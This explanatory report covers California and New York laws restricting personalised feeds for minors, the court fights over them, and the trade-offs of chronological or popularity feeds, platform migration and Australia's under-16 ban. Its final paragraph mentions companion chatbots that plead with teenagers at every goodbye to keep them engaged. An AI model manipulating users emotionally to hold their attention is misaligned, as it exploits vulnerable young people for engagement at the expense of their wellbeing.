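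California's law has been in court since 2024, when NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided on 31 December 2024, Judge Edward Davila found that the law's limits on notifications probably violated the First Amendment but that its rules on feeds and default settings probably did not. The Ninth Circuit appeals court later held that NetChoice could not bring the companies' claims for them, so Meta, YouTube and TikTok filed their own suits in November 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Social media giants relaunch fight against state's personalized-feed ban* (2025).

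The companies argue that arranging posts is a form of speech, just as choosing articles is for a newspaper. In its complaint, Meta (2025) says it makes "expressive choices" about what its feeds display and in what order, based on its own values and policies. The companies rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court treated platforms' moderation of content as protected expression. That decision left open whether the same protection applies when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour.

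On 5 August 2026, Davila again refused to block the rules on feeds. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), he reasoned that a platform makes a value judgment when it bars self-harm content, but that it shows someone cat videos because an algorithm predicts the person will watch them, not because anyone at the company thinks cats are good. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

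This distinction is hard to apply because real feeds do both. Meta may move a post about self-harm down the feed because of its policies and move a football clip up because of a boy's viewing history. On Davila's reasoning, a feed has less protection the more closely it follows engagement, so a company could strengthen its case by adding more judgments of its own. The image of a mirror weakens a company's claim to protection, but it also lets the company say that it isn't manipulating a teenager if its feed only reflects what she already wants. Supporters of the law reply that the feed does more than reflect. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief for the state in the earlier case, argues that such feeds track users' behaviour to manipulate them into staying.

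Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the judge also refused to pause the law while the companies appealed. In September, Google, Meta and TikTok asked the federal appeals court to block enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026), and California urged it to refuse. So far the courts have ruled only on which side is likely to win.

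New York's final rules, published in July 2026, cover services that get at least 20% of their user interactions from personalised feeds, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026). Companies must offer a way to prove age without a government document. Vielkind (2026), in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, describes one such method from Verifymy, a firm that sells age checks. The firm looks up where someone has used their email address, since an address used with a mortgage lender probably belongs to an adult. Adults who rent and have no credit card may be harder to recognise.

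NetChoice sued New York on 23 November. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January* (2026) reports NetChoice's argument that the law interferes with how platforms arrange speech and makes adults give up privacy to keep their feeds. New York's limit on overnight alerts may be especially vulnerable because Judge Davila found that California's restrictions on notifications were probably unconstitutional, although his finding does not bind the New York court.

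EFF objects to California's law more for its effect on teenagers than on companies. In *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) argues that minors have their own right to receive what other people post, and that the law makes them ask their parents' permission before a platform may recommend it. EFF filed a brief making this argument with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Chamber of Progress (2026), a technology industry group, adds that algorithms help young people find a community and useful information among the many posts online.

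New York's law doesn't remove any posts, and minors can still search and see posts from accounts they follow. A girl who wants astronomy videos can search for "astronomy". But a boy who is starting to think he may be gay might not know whom to follow or what to search for, and a personalised feed could lead him to people like him. He could get the feed back with a parent's consent, but he may be very reluctant to ask for it. The stricter European proposals would avoid this problem for a 16-year-old if they let him turn on the feed without a parent's consent.

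No one knows how many teenagers would miss something important. The briefs predict this loss from how feeds work, much as critics of feeds predict lasting harm to children's values. California could find out more by asking teenagers, before and after a platform changes their feeds, what they have recently discovered and where.

### What takes the place of a personalised feed

A platform that stops using a teenager's history to choose posts needs another method, such as showing posts from accounts she follows in chronological order or showing whatever is popular. In the Facebook and Instagram trial by Guess and colleagues, the chronological feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook it contained fewer uncivil posts. The change had both drawbacks and benefits, but the trial measured them only for American adults during an election.

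A feed based on popularity would spread some risks more evenly without removing them. Suppose 1,000 girls each watch 100 videos a day. With a personalised feed, 50 girls get 40 dieting videos each and the others get none. With a feed of popular videos, all 1,000 get two each. The total is 2,000 either way. If the danger comes from seeing one such video after another, as the European Commission argues about TikTok's rabbit holes, the popular feed is much safer. If a single video can start a problem, the popular feed exposes 950 more girls to that risk.

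Young people may also move to other platforms. In the same trial, Instagram users who got the chronological feed spent less time on Instagram but more on TikTok and YouTube, where feeds are also personalised. A law that covers all large platforms would prevent much of this shift, but it might push some teenagers towards small platforms that regulators rarely check.

Australia provides the best early evidence on whether children who are kept off social media move to other apps. Since December 2025, social media platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. In January 2026, the eSafety Commissioner reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Downloads of alternative apps had jumped when the law took effect, but use of those apps had not risen in the same way. This suggests that many children tried a substitute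 but few kept using it, at least in the first month.

The figures are hard to interpret because one child may have had several accounts, and some children will have opened new ones with a false age. Children can also watch YouTube without an account. The platform then has less of their history, but they don't get the protective settings attached to a teenager's account. Australia's law takes away the account altogether, so its effects may overstate how many teenagers would leave because their feed became less personal.

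Chatbot use may be harder to contain, because a teenager can switch companions without her friends having to move too. The law firm CMS warns that a ban could let bad actors reach minors through illicit services, and cites Character.AI's decision to bar minors in October 2025 as a precedent for teenagers getting round restrictions. Any estimate of how many would move to a worse service is again a prediction. A 15-year-old would probably be more likely to look for another companion if a rule took hers away overnight than if it only stopped the companion from pleading with her at every goodbye.
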